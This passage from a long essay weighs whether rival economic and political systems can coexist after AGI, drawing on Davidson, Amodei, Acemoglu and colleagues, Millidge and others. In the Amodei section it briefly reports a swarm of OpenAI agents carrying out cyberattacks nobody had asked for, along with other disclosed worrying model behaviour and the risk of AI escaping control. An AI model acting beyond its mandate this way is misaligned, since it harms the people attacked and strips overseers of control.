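A bloc that could outgrow the rest might still hesitate to do so, because its members could later be outgrown themselves. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of those 26 can do it again. People who foresee this may prefer that no group outgrows another.

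Davidson replies that some people will take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help the members make binding promises not to split. Davidson finds it more persuasive that a shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc against outsiders without giving any part of it a reason to break away. Davidson adds that a single country would have a government that could stop part of its economy from splitting off. But a single country may never reach half of world output, and the bloc that already has half is made up of governments that can leave.

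Davidson concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion, and is unsure whether anyone will make that effort. Even if a bloc succeeded, it might still contain several social and economic systems. America's allies already differ from the United States, and from one another, in how much their governments own and redistribute.

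### Space resources and a single company

A technological lead may be temporary, because followers can catch up once the leader runs out of things to discover. Davidson argues that the leader could make its position permanent by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so controlling the rest of the solar system would matter far more than controlling any territory on Earth.

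If countries took these resources in proportion to their output, one with 60% of the world economy would get 60% of the solar system, and their relative shares would stay the same. But a country that temporarily reached 90% could claim 90% of the resources and keep them even after others had copied all its techniques. To increase its share by taking resources, a country would need a winner-takes-all advantage, such as being able to keep everyone else out by arriving first. Davidson leaves open whether space would work like that.

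A single company might conceivably outgrow the world too. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all the world's capacity for intellectual work. Then, before a competitor caught up, it would have to build more physical capital than everyone else owned, about $400 trillion by Davidson's estimate. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson expects physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

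Davidson considers this outcome unlikely. According to a later note in the essay, however, it is more plausible than the original calculation suggests, because AI might advance well beyond AGI before the industrial race began. A company can also control its sales more tightly than a country can, but its own government would have strong security reasons to step in, since industrial capacity on that scale could become military power.

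### The case for a democratic lead

The version of this view that influences policy holds only that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI, not that they must produce nearly all the world's output. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026 by the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that the political systems that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. It says the Chinese Communist Party could use a lead to automate repression, which has always depended on human enforcers, and to strengthen its army. It adds that a close race would tempt American and Chinese companies to release models before testing them properly.

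Anthropic describes a feedback like Davidson's by which a lead would grow, but with computing power in place of output. Companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their models increasingly help to build the next ones. Anthropic judged American models to be at least several months ahead. It thought the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. All three measures are meant to limit diffusion, which Davidson thinks is the most likely reason an attempt to outgrow the world would fail.

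In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined this case with a call to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently shown how badly control could fail by carrying out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

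But Amodei also argues in the essay that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed by more, he says, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

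A country that is two years ahead thus has up to two years to spend on safety, while one that is three months ahead has only three months. The essay can therefore call for slower progress at home while urging Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) maintained both positions and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

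### Whether a lead in models would bring domination

In his essay, Amodei says little about how a better model would lead to military control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a country would be leading in. An American model might solve the hardest mathematical problem while Chinese systems run in more factories and hospitals. A large gap in one capability could be decisive, for instance if one side could carry out cyberattacks that the other could neither detect nor recover from. But the advantage would have to be usable at scale and last beyond the next model release. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, which a country does not get just by having the best model.

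Other critics doubt that any lead will last, or that the next two years will decide the outcome. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor showing that users' favourite model changed nearly every month. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that only a short period matters, and notes that Amodei had already published a version of the two-scenario argument in January 2025.

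The Cursor data cover products on sale but not the models that companies keep for their own research, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Davidson's argument also supplies part of the link that Bauschard finds missing, because very fast growth could turn an early lead in AI into factories, energy and weapons. This would happen only if the leading country or bloc had more than half of world output and could keep its techniques from spreading, and a lead of several months in AI models doesn't guarantee either condition.

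Bauschard also says the essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of governments when the subject is China. This is not quite fair to Amodei, who lists loss of control by Chinese projects as a separate danger. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, has a better objection to the same passage, which credits American companies with carefully preventing such failures even though OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. Anthropic's May paper, however, gives some evidence that Chinese developers lag on safety, since only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025.

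Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic also competes with Chinese open-source models, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This is a reason to look for support from people who do not profit from export controls, though it does not make the argument wrong.

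China's response may be the hardest problem for anyone seeking a large, lasting lead. Its commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Davidson's growth model cannot rule this out, because it assumes that nobody intervenes by force. A larger lead would give American companies more time for safety, but it would also give China more reason to act before the lead grew further.

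## The view that different systems can sustain one another

The leading country in Davidson's scenario can outgrow the rest of the world only if its techniques do not spread to other countries. If they do spread, a country can invent less than its rivals and still grow as fast as they do, while its people have more equality or security than people in the leading country. Different systems might then last because each is the best response to the others.

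Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017), in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, built a model in which different systems can sustain one another. Under "cutthroat" capitalism, which they associate with the United States, entrepreneurs who succeed earn much more than those who fail. Under "cuddly" capitalism, which they associate with Scandinavia, both earn the same, so entrepreneurs don't bear the risk of failure but have no financial reason to make the extra effort that innovation takes. The terms cover only this gap among entrepreneurs, so a cutthroat country could still have a generous safety net for the poor.

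Friedrich Hayek similarly wrote that an egalitarian society could advance by borrowing knowledge from countries that had done the work of producing it, though its progress would be "essentially parasitical". Acemoglu and colleagues agree that countries can advance this way but find that the borrowers may be better off than the countries they borrow from.

### Innovation by leaders and followers

A country's output in the model comes from labour and from a range of intermediate goods, such as machines and components. Let Lⱼ be the labour of country j, Nⱼ the number of designs it knows how to make, xⱼ(n) the amount it uses of good n, and β the weight of labour in production. Output is then

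Yⱼ = [Lⱼ^β / (1 − β)] × ∫ xⱼ(n)^(1−β) dn, with n running from 0 to Nⱼ

Firms end up using the same amount of every good, so income is simply proportional to Nⱼ, the country's know-how. Know-how grows according to

dNⱼ/dt = gⱼ × N^φ × Nⱼ^(1−φ)

Here N is the know-how of the most advanced country (the world frontier), gⱼ is the country's own rate of innovation, and φ measures how strongly a country benefits from what others know. Dividing by Nⱼ gives a growth rate of gⱼ(N/Nⱼ)^φ. A country that is further behind grows faster for the same effort because it has more to copy.

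The innovation rate depends on rewards. An entrepreneur who makes an effort gives up a fraction γ of their time and succeeds with probability q₁. Without the effort, the probability is only q₀. Nobody else can observe the effort, so a country has to buy it by letting successful entrepreneurs earn more. If Rs is the income of a successful entrepreneur, Ru that of an unsuccessful one, and θ their aversion to risk, they make the effort only if Rs/Ru is at least

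A = [1 + (1 − (1 − γ)^(1−θ)) / (q₁(1 − γ)^(1−θ) − q₀)]^(1/(1−θ))

A cutthroat country has this gap in pay and innovates at a rate g₁, proportional to q₁. A cuddly country pays everyone the same and innovates at the lower rate g₀, proportional to q₀.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from American data on top incomes and business success, and from growth figures for 20 other rich countries from 1970 to 2005. In their estimates, A is 2.95, so a successful entrepreneur must earn about three times as much as an unsuccessful one. The cutthroat rate g₁ is 2.1% a year, g₀ is 82% of that, and φ is 0.51.

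Suppose a cuddly country starts level with a cutthroat leader. At first it grows at only 1.7% a year and falls behind. But the widening gap gives it more to copy, and its growth recovers towards 2.1%. Setting the two growth rates equal gives its final position:

Nⱼ/N = (g₀/g₁)^(1/φ)

With these numbers, the cuddly country settles at about 68% of the leader's income and then grows as fast as the leader. If it turned cutthroat, it would eventually close the gap, but its long-run growth would still be 2.1%. A follower's innovation therefore raises only its own level of income.

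The leader has nobody to copy, so if it turned cuddly, the frontier would grow at 1.7%. After a century the frontier would be about 31% lower than otherwise, and every country that copies from it would have less to copy.

### Why one country stays cutthroat

With a discount rate of 1% a year and θ equal to 2, the same estimates give the payoffs below for two countries that start with equal know-how and each choose one system permanently. Country A's payoff is listed first. A payoff of 102 is worth as much as a payoff of 100 with 2% more consumption every year.

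| | B is cutthroat | B is cuddly |
|---|---|---|
| A is cutthroat | 100, 100 | 100, 102 |
| A is cuddly | 102, 100 | 98, 98 |

If country B is cutthroat, country A does better by being cuddly. If B is cuddly, A does better by being cutthroat, because otherwise neither country pushes the frontier forward at the faster rate. The stable outcomes therefore have one country of each kind. This is a form of frequency-dependent selection, since each system is worth more when the other country doesn't use it.

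The cuddly country is poorer, but its people are better off. The risk and effort of cutthroat capitalism reduce citizens' welfare by as much as losing about 11% of their consumption would. The cuddly country avoids that loss immediately, while its income slips only slowly. The cutthroat country would prefer to be in the cuddly country's position, but it would be worse off if it adopted the cuddly country's rules.

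In a world of many countries, one cutthroat leader is enough, and the rest can be cuddly. Countries that start far behind are an exception. They gain so much from catching up that they do best to start cutthroat and become cuddly later. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that South Korea and Taiwan followed this path. Both industrialised with little social insurance and expanded it once they were richer.

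Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates fall comfortably within the range where the two systems coexist, but the range is narrow. Their figure of 82% for cuddly innovation has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the other values stayed the same, the follower would do better to turn cutthroat too at 77%, and the leader would do better to turn cuddly at 87%. The model shows how two systems could sustain each other, but it is weak evidence that American and Scandinavian capitalism do. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves call the ideas speculative and the question largely empirical.

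The table doesn't determine which of two equal countries becomes the cutthroat one, so domestic politics may decide it. Suppose a strong social democratic party in country A forbids successful entrepreneurs to earn 2.95 times as much as unsuccessful ones. A can then no longer be cutthroat, so B's best response is to become cutthroat. A's people get 102 and B's get 100. In effect, A has exported its conflict over inequality to B, where unsuccessful entrepreneurs are worse off. But if both countries have such a party, both get 98.

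### Medicines and Nordic inventors

The paper's main case study is medicine. When Acemoglu and colleagues wrote, the United States was the only rich country in their comparison that did not control drug prices. They cite a finding that brand-name drugs cost about 24% less on Canadian pharmacy websites than on American ones. A drug needs to be discovered only once, so patients in other countries benefit from research that high American prices help pay for. Both sides also resist trade that would even out prices. American law forbids people to reimport prescription drugs, and the Canadian Pharmacists' Association supports a ban on exporting them.

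In 2006 American drug companies spent 21.8% of their sales on research, compared with 10.4% for German companies and 8.7% for French ones. But British companies spent 23.1% despite price controls, and the figures vary from year to year. European companies also earn money from American patients, and in 1999 they held 24% of the North American market. The case therefore supports the idea that cheap medicine in Europe depends partly on expensive medicine in America, but it is weaker evidence about where inventors work best. A 2022 law has also weakened the contrast by letting Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some drugs.

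Nordic economists have disputed the broader claim that their countries depend on American innovation. In *Are the Nordic Countries Really Less Innovative Than the US?* (2012), Maliranta, Määttänen and Vihriälä responded to an earlier version of the model, published as *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?* (2012). They counted inventions whose inventors had sought patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2008 Sweden had 88.3 of these per million people, Finland 63.9, Denmark 60.5 and the United States 48.7. Finnish manufacturing, excluding information technology, also produced 13% more per hour than American manufacturing in 2007.

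People's Policy Project's *The Nordic Model Invents The Goods* credits Nordic innovation to universal welfare, strong unions and a large public sector. Jacobin's *A Socialism That Invents* (2025) argues that the Nordic countries out-innovate the United States.

A larger country can do more to advance technology even if it invents less per head. The United States has so many more people that in 2008 it produced about ten times as many of these patents as Sweden, Finland and Denmark combined. But the per-head figures cast doubt on the assumption that fast innovation needs cutthroat rewards. If Swedes invent more per head in a more equal society, Americans could perhaps become more equal without slowing innovation anywhere, and neither system would depend on the other.

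One reply is that Nordic countries reward entrepreneurs more than their reputation suggests. Maliranta and colleagues point out that these countries tax income from capital at a flat rate, and that Sweden has abolished its wealth and inheritance taxes. They add that a good safety net may encourage people to take risks. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that this is possible but leave it out of their model.

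### When the leader stops sharing

The two systems sustain each other only if a few advanced countries contribute most of the world's new knowledge. If every country's innovation contributed equally, the leader would have no special reason to accept cutthroat rewards, and similar countries would tend to choose the same system.

They also need the leader's knowledge to reach the followers. An AI company that keeps its models and methods secret, or a government that orders it to, lowers φ. The follower's final income then falls steeply, from 68% of the leader's when φ is 0.51 to about 14% when φ is 0.1. When φ is zero, the follower copies nothing, the gap in growth rates becomes permanent, and the follower's share of output shrinks towards zero, as in the simplest two-system model above. Followers could still pay to use a closed AI model, but they would not learn how to build one, and the leader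 could cut them off.

AI might also remove the need for cutthroat rewards. In the model, they serve only to motivate human effort that nobody can observe. As γ, the time this effort takes, approaches zero, A approaches 1. If machines did the research, a leader could pay everyone equally without slowing innovation, although the people who finance the machines might still demand a high return. The systems would then converge as the leader became more like its followers.

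The model also leaves out the use of force, and a country with two thirds of its rival's income per head may find it harder to defend its choices militarily than to pay for them.

### Systems that perform equally well

Two systems can also last because neither outperforms the other. Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), place rich countries along a spectrum. In liberal market economies, such as the United States, firms deal with workers, investors and suppliers mainly through competitive markets and formal contracts. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany, they rely more on long-term relationships, shared information and negotiation. The two types differ in how firms bargain over wages, train workers, raise money, work with other firms and win their employees' cooperation.

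Hall and Soskice, quoted in *Varieties of Capitalism and Innovative Enterprise* (2007), argue that liberal economies can perform as well overall as coordinated ones, but in quite different ways. According to Acemoglu and colleagues' summary of the theory, liberal economies do better at radical innovation, in fields such as software and biotechnology, while coordinated economies do better at steady improvement, in fields such as machine tools and transport equipment. If so, each can buy from the other what it makes less well itself.

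Switching from one type to the other is hard because each type's institutions support one another. For example, if employers and unions set wages for a whole industry, a firm can train apprentices with less fear that a competitor will lure them away with higher pay. A government that abolished such bargaining might damage training without meaning to. This helps explain why competition did not quickly make all rich countries alike.

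In Hall and Soskice's theory, the United States could become a coordinated economy by reforming many institutions at once, and it would lose little growth. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a similar change would slow growth everywhere. If the American system disappeared, German capitalism could carry on in Hall and Soskice's theory, but a cuddly country in Acemoglu and colleagues' model would lose the source of its growth and might have to turn cutthroat.

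Critics have called the varieties of capitalism theory too static and argued that decades of market reform have blurred the distinction it draws. AI may pose a further problem for the theory. Wage bargaining, training and cooperation inside the firm are all relationships between firms and workers. If AI replaces most workers, these relationships will matter much less, and so will the national differences that depend on them.

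### Competition between only two states

Neither theory deals with the rivalry for power that worries MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, on the 2025 meeting, describes Patell's reply as a direct rebuttal, based on evolutionary game theory, for a world with only two states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute gives two competing states as just one example of the conditions under which an equilibrium can preserve welfare.

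The published summaries include neither the payoffs nor a proof, so it is unclear how demanding the conditions are. Even if a good equilibrium exists, two states may not reach it, because the same game might also have a bad one. An arrangement that is stable between two rivals may also fail when a third emerges. The United States and China lead in AI, but other states also have armies and might acquire the same technology.

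### Communities that people choose

Some philosophers would plan for several systems to last. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a framework within which people could found, join and leave communities with very different rules, as long as no community imposed its rules on the others. Nozick thought people differ too much for any single society to be best for everyone.

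*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) applies this framework to a world with AGI. Each community would need to pass on its way of life to new members and keep its borders open enough for people to leave and ideas to enter. If the borders are too open, an expansionist culture might absorb the others, for example through AI propaganda tailored to each individual. If they are closed, people may be stuck in a community they would rather leave.

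A filter that protects a community from hostile propaganda can also keep out the news that life is better elsewhere. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of the essay, thinks a workable middle way depends on whether communities can make such defences selective, and treats this as an open question.

Even without AGI, the present world is a long way from Nozick's framework. Governments restrict immigration, and existing states own nearly all the land, so people who dislike every available society can rarely start another. Ramsahoye suggests that founding a charter city, a new city with special laws, comes closest.

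Coexistence would not guarantee that the systems were good. If no community could influence another, cruel ones would last along with kind ones. Ramsahoye therefore makes non-interference conditional on each community letting its members leave.

### Trade between groups with different aims

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether groups with different moral views could each get most of what they want by trading. They imagine that most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants to create as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, so both would get a future close to the best they could hope for.

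Such bargains work best when one group needs few resources. Suppose the first group gets 90% of what it wants from a tenth of the resources, while the second group's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share. If they fight, with equal chances of winning everything, each gets half of what it wants on average. If they agree to give the first group 10% of the resources and the second 90%, each gets 90% of what it wants. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) likewise argues that rivals may both do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything.

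If both groups' satisfaction rises in proportion to their share, an equal split gives each 50%, which is no better on average than the fight, except that it avoids the damage and risk of fighting. They could still gain if one use of resources served both. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. But they think such overlap is unlikely when each group has a very particular idea of the best use of every resource. Similar aims don't necessarily help, since two groups that value worship but have different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with environmentalists.

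Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make bargaining easier. It could find deals that people had overlooked and make contracts that nobody can break. But it might also make threats more effective. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. People with scruples may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether a legal system that everyone would accept could reliably prevent this.

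A group also needs something to bargain with. If a few people hold all the power, most moral views may have nobody to represent them. Under majority rule, a majority might ban something it merely dislikes, even if a minority values it above everything else. The small, prosperous community described earlier could therefore want very little and still not get it if its large neighbour had no reason to make a deal.

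MacAskill's broader aim is what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards a very good future without first deciding what that future is. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that in this state existential risk would be very low and many moral points of view could flourish. Pluralism is valuable here partly because people may be wrong about what is best, and a world with only one system would have fewer ways to discover the mistake.

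### Who enforces the framework

Somebody has to protect the right to leave, uphold contracts and stop one community from conquering another. Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation to do this and to contain expansionist cultures. If a regime trapped its people, the federation could take targeted, non-violent action against it. Ramsahoye also suggests a parliament in which AI agents would speak for the different cultures.

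A federation strong enough to restrain every member would be a singleton, and its controllers could be as tyrannical or mistaken as Carlsmith fears. They would also have to decide which cultures are expansionist. Many religions seek converts and many democracies try to spread democracy, so the controllers could exclude much of the existing world.

Without such a federation, upholding the rules would have to be each community's best option. Ramsahoye wants an arrangement of this kind but does not show how to build one. The closest example here is the cutthroat and cuddly equilibrium, in which each country keeps its own system because switching would make it worse off. But that equilibrium only gives countries a reason not to change their own rules, and a strong country might still gain by seizing a weak one.

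### The Amish inside the United States

The Amish show that a small community can keep its own way of life when a larger state enforces the wider rules. They are Christian communities, mostly in the United States, that travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Israel's kibbutzim also live by their own rules inside a much larger state.

The Amish population is growing quickly. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts it at 421,200 in North America in June 2026, up 32% since 2017. Holmes's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* gives a figure of 5,000 for 1900. Elizabethtown College says the population doubles about every 20 years, although at last year's growth rate of 2.5%, doubling would take about 28 years.

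The Amish grow almost entirely through births, because very few outsiders join. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. If each couple has five children and 85% of them stay, about 4.25 people replace every two, which more than doubles the community in a generation. A society that refuses much of modern technology is therefore growing faster than the one around it, though it is tiny in output and military strength and makes up only about one American in 800.

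The Amish have relied on Congress and the Supreme Court for exemptions from American laws that conflict with their rules. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the federal pension scheme, which they object to on religious grounds. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. But in *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay Social Security taxes for his Amish workers. Congress extended the exemption to such cases in 1988.

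The Amish also depend on their neighbours for security and trade. They are pacifists, so they rely on American police and soldiers for protection. When they found new settlements, according to Elizabethtown College, they look for reasonably priced farmland, specialised work outside farming, and governments, services and economic conditions that suit their way of life. They founded 43 new settlements in North America in the past year. Being able to move gives them some freedom to choose among local governments, but moving abroad has been harder. Amish groups started two settlements in South America in 2015, and the one in Argentina later broke up.

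AI could put pressure on this arrangement even if nobody became hostile to the Amish. They have to buy land in the same market as everyone else, and their growing population needs more of it. If data centres, power plants and automated farms bid up the price, an Amish family might keep every legal exemption it has and still be unable to afford a farm. The United States could reserve or subsidise land for the community at very little cost relative to the size of its economy. But the Amish could not force it to, and they would have little to offer in return.

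## The view that competition favours cooperative and free societies

The Amish can only hope that the society around them stays tolerant. Optimists consider such hopes reasonable because they think tolerance and cooperation help a society compete. They disagree with pessimists, who see kindness as a disadvantage that ruthless rivals avoid. Optimists argue that kindness itself arose from competition, and that people who trust one another can do things together that enemies cannot.

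### Cooperation as a product of competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this case in San Diego in December 2025, at a workshop on life after AGI. The talk was partly a response to *Meditations on Moloch*. If harsh competition strips away everything except the drive to reproduce, Millidge argued, it should have done so in nature long ago. Plankton, for example, all live on sunlight in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single best plankton has replaced the rest.

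Millidge gives several reasons why many species coexist. Doubling the investment in one ability usually brings less than twice the benefit. An organism has limited energy and can't be the best at everything, which favours specialists. Each new species also creates niches for others. And as one species becomes common, the others gain more by evolving to counter it. This is frequency-dependent selection, which in the earlier model kept either system from driving out the other. Millidge compares it to coalition politics, where everyone bands together against whoever is taking over.

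Millidge argues that human values have a similar origin. People who form a group can beat people who fight alone, but the group breaks up if its members cheat one another. Affection holds allies together, and anger makes them punish cheats. Millidge even defends envy, because a member who becomes far stronger than the rest can ignore the rules. Societies later added norms such as honour and justice, and eventually liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs work together. Millidge notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

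The past success of free and cooperative societies is weak evidence that competition favours them, because the same societies also had the first steam engines and the largest navies. Competition has sustained many kinds of organism, including plankton, but most species that ever lived are extinct. Competition between AI-run societies might likewise produce great variety without preserving any system that people now care about.

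### What cooperation depends on

Millidge lists six conditions under which competition tends to produce cooperative values. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain anyone who tries to dominate. They need something to gain from dealing with one another. They must be able to police cheating, remember who cheated, and communicate. Finally, they must be unable to calculate the best move in every situation, because an agent that could work out exactly when stealing was safe would have no use for a general rule against it.

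A standard model from game theory, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows how some of these conditions fit together. Two countries have an agreement that each can keep or break. In each round a country gets R if both keep it, T if it cheats while the other side keeps it, and P once cooperation has ended. Let δ be the probability that they will deal with each other for another round, and q the probability that the victim detects cheating and stops cooperating for good. Keeping the agreement pays if

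δ ≥ (T − R) / [T − R + q(R − P)]

Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. If the victim always notices, the countries need at least a 50% chance of meeting again. If the victim notices only a quarter of the time, they need at least an 80% chance.

AI could make cooperation easier. Millidge points out that AI systems might remember every past dealing, share their internal states directly and inspect one another's reasoning for signs of deceit. But AI could also break the conditions that cooperation depends on. Some systems might become far more powerful than others. An immortal system that wanted only paperclips would have little to trade with one that wanted only staplers. Very clever systems might replace moral rules with constant calculation of when to betray others. If monitoring were perfect, nobody could cheat, and values that evolved to prevent cheating might lose their purpose and disappear.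 Millidge thinks that last change might be good.

Better cooperation could also end the coexistence of separate societies. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to rely on a general who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. Millidge thinks these problems are the main reason no ancient empire kept growing until it ruled the world. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Minds might then merge into larger and larger ones until only one, a singleton, was left. Millidge hopes such a singleton would have fairly good values, because many different minds would have to want to join it.

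Whether there are many AI systems of similar strength depends on how fast a leader can improve itself. In a companion essay, Millidge compares the leader's head start with the time it needs to double its abilities. If training a successor takes three to six months and the nearest rival is only a few months behind, the leader will complete one or two rounds of self-improvement before the rival begins. Millidge weakly expects that no runaway lead will develop, but considers the question very uncertain.

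### Cooperation that leaves out the weak

The prisoner's dilemma above shows why, as Carlsmith noted, the strong may have no reason to be kind to the weak. Suppose one country is strong enough to take most of what it wants after relations break down, so that its P is 4, more than the 3 it gets from keeping the agreement. The agreement is then not worth keeping for that country at any value of δ, even if the weaker side is certain to notice a breach.

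Many groups have cooperated among themselves while dominating others. The citizens of ancient Athens governed themselves and owned slaves. Britain extended the vote at home in the 19th century while it ruled an empire abroad. Humans cooperate with one another on a huge scale and raise animals for food. These examples don't contradict Millidge's theory, because its first condition for cooperation is roughly equal power. But that condition means that cooperating AI systems, or rich states run by them, could treat everyone outside the coalition badly.

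Millidge admits to having no good answer. One suggestion is to build as many AI systems with good values as possible, so that they can band together against the others. Another is to connect human brains directly to computers so that people could take part in an AI society, though groups such as the Amish would presumably have little interest in this.

### Why groups with trust can spread

Cultural group selection applies a similar argument to human history. In this theory, norms and institutions spread because groups that have them outcompete or outgrow others or attract imitators. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich are among its best-known proponents. The main difficulty for the theory is that an honest person may do worse than a cheating neighbour, even though a group of honest people does better than a group of cheats.

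In a hypothetical example, two groups start with 100 people each. In the first, 80% of members keep their word even when they would gain by cheating, and in the second only 20% do. Over a generation, the first group grows by 40% and the second by 10%, while some people in both groups learn to cheat. If the honest share falls by 2 percentage points in each group, 129 of the 250 people are honest at the end, or 51.6%, up from 50%. If it falls by 5 points in each group, the overall share drops to 48.6%.

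The biologist George Price's equation for selection gives the general rule:

change in honest share = Cov(w, p)/w̄ − loss within groups

Here p is the honest share of each group, w is the factor by which the group grows, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term measures how much faster the more honest groups grow. In the example it adds 3.6 points, so honesty spreads if the loss within groups is smaller.

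With genes, migration soon makes neighbouring groups alike, so the covariance is usually small. Boyd and Richerson argue that cultural differences between groups last longer, because newcomers tend to adopt local customs, people copy the majority, and neighbours punish those who break the rules. These habits also make cheating less rewarding. A group's norms can disappear without the group dying out, since its members can copy a more successful neighbour. Only historical evidence can show how often groups did die out.

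In Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, one of Henrich's examples is the worldwide spread of belief in "big gods" with power over life and death. According to the theory, people who think a god is watching are more likely to deal honestly with strangers, which helps large groups trade and fight together. Trust and restraint on rulers could help modern societies in a similar way, because people lend more readily to strangers they trust to repay them and invest more if they don't expect the government to seize the returns.

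But selection between groups favours whatever helps the group, including obedience, the punishment of dissenters and a willingness to kill outsiders. Sparta was highly cooperative but not free. Useful norms may also spread without selection. Lewens, in *Cultural Selection*, argues that selection is not necessary to explain how cultural practices become well adapted, and combines selection with cultural attraction theory, which holds that people tend to reshape what they learn towards certain forms. If people adopted freedom because they found it appealing, its spread would be weaker evidence that it helps a country to win.

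### Democracy and growth

An old argument for free societies is that markets use knowledge no central planner could gather. The effect of elections is easier to measure. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. They counted a country as democratic only if several existing indices agreed. By this measure, they found 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it.

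A simple comparison of incomes before and after these transitions would mislead, because dictatorships often fall during economic crises. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues therefore estimated the equation

yₜ = βDₜ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + γ₃yₜ₋₃ + γ₄yₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of a country's GDP per head, and D is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier years of income control for the crisis. The country effect captures lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect captures worldwide booms and slumps. Becoming a democracy adds β, or about 0.8%, to income in the first year. Because most of each year's gain carries over to the next, the long-run effect is β divided by 1 minus the sum of the γs. The γs sum to 0.963, so the long-run effect is about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 35%.

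Two other methods gave similar results. Modelling how likely each country was to democratise, given its recent income, gave a gain of 20–25%. Using waves of democratisation in a country's region to predict its own transition gave a gain of about 25% after 25 years. The gains seemed to come from more investment, schooling and health care, as well as economic reform and less unrest, though the evidence on these causes was less clear.

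This is good evidence that democracy helps, but the effect is modest. The democracies in the sample were on average about four times as rich as the other countries, and Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that a 20% effect explains hardly any of that difference. The estimate also describes a one-time rise in income, not permanently faster growth. If two economies start equal and one becomes 21% larger, its share of their combined output rises from 50% to 55% and then stays there.

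The gain is also slow. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer than nondemocracies after five or six years, and that the 20% gain takes 25 years. If AI decided the competition between systems within a decade, most of this advantage would come too late. Some of it might also vanish if AI replaced workers, since better schools and hospitals raise output mainly by making workers more productive.

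### Surveillance and innovation in China

Economists have long expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because inventors fear the ruler will seize what they build and rulers fear new technology will weaken their power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial recognition in China was an exception. They combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records and the software registered by 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

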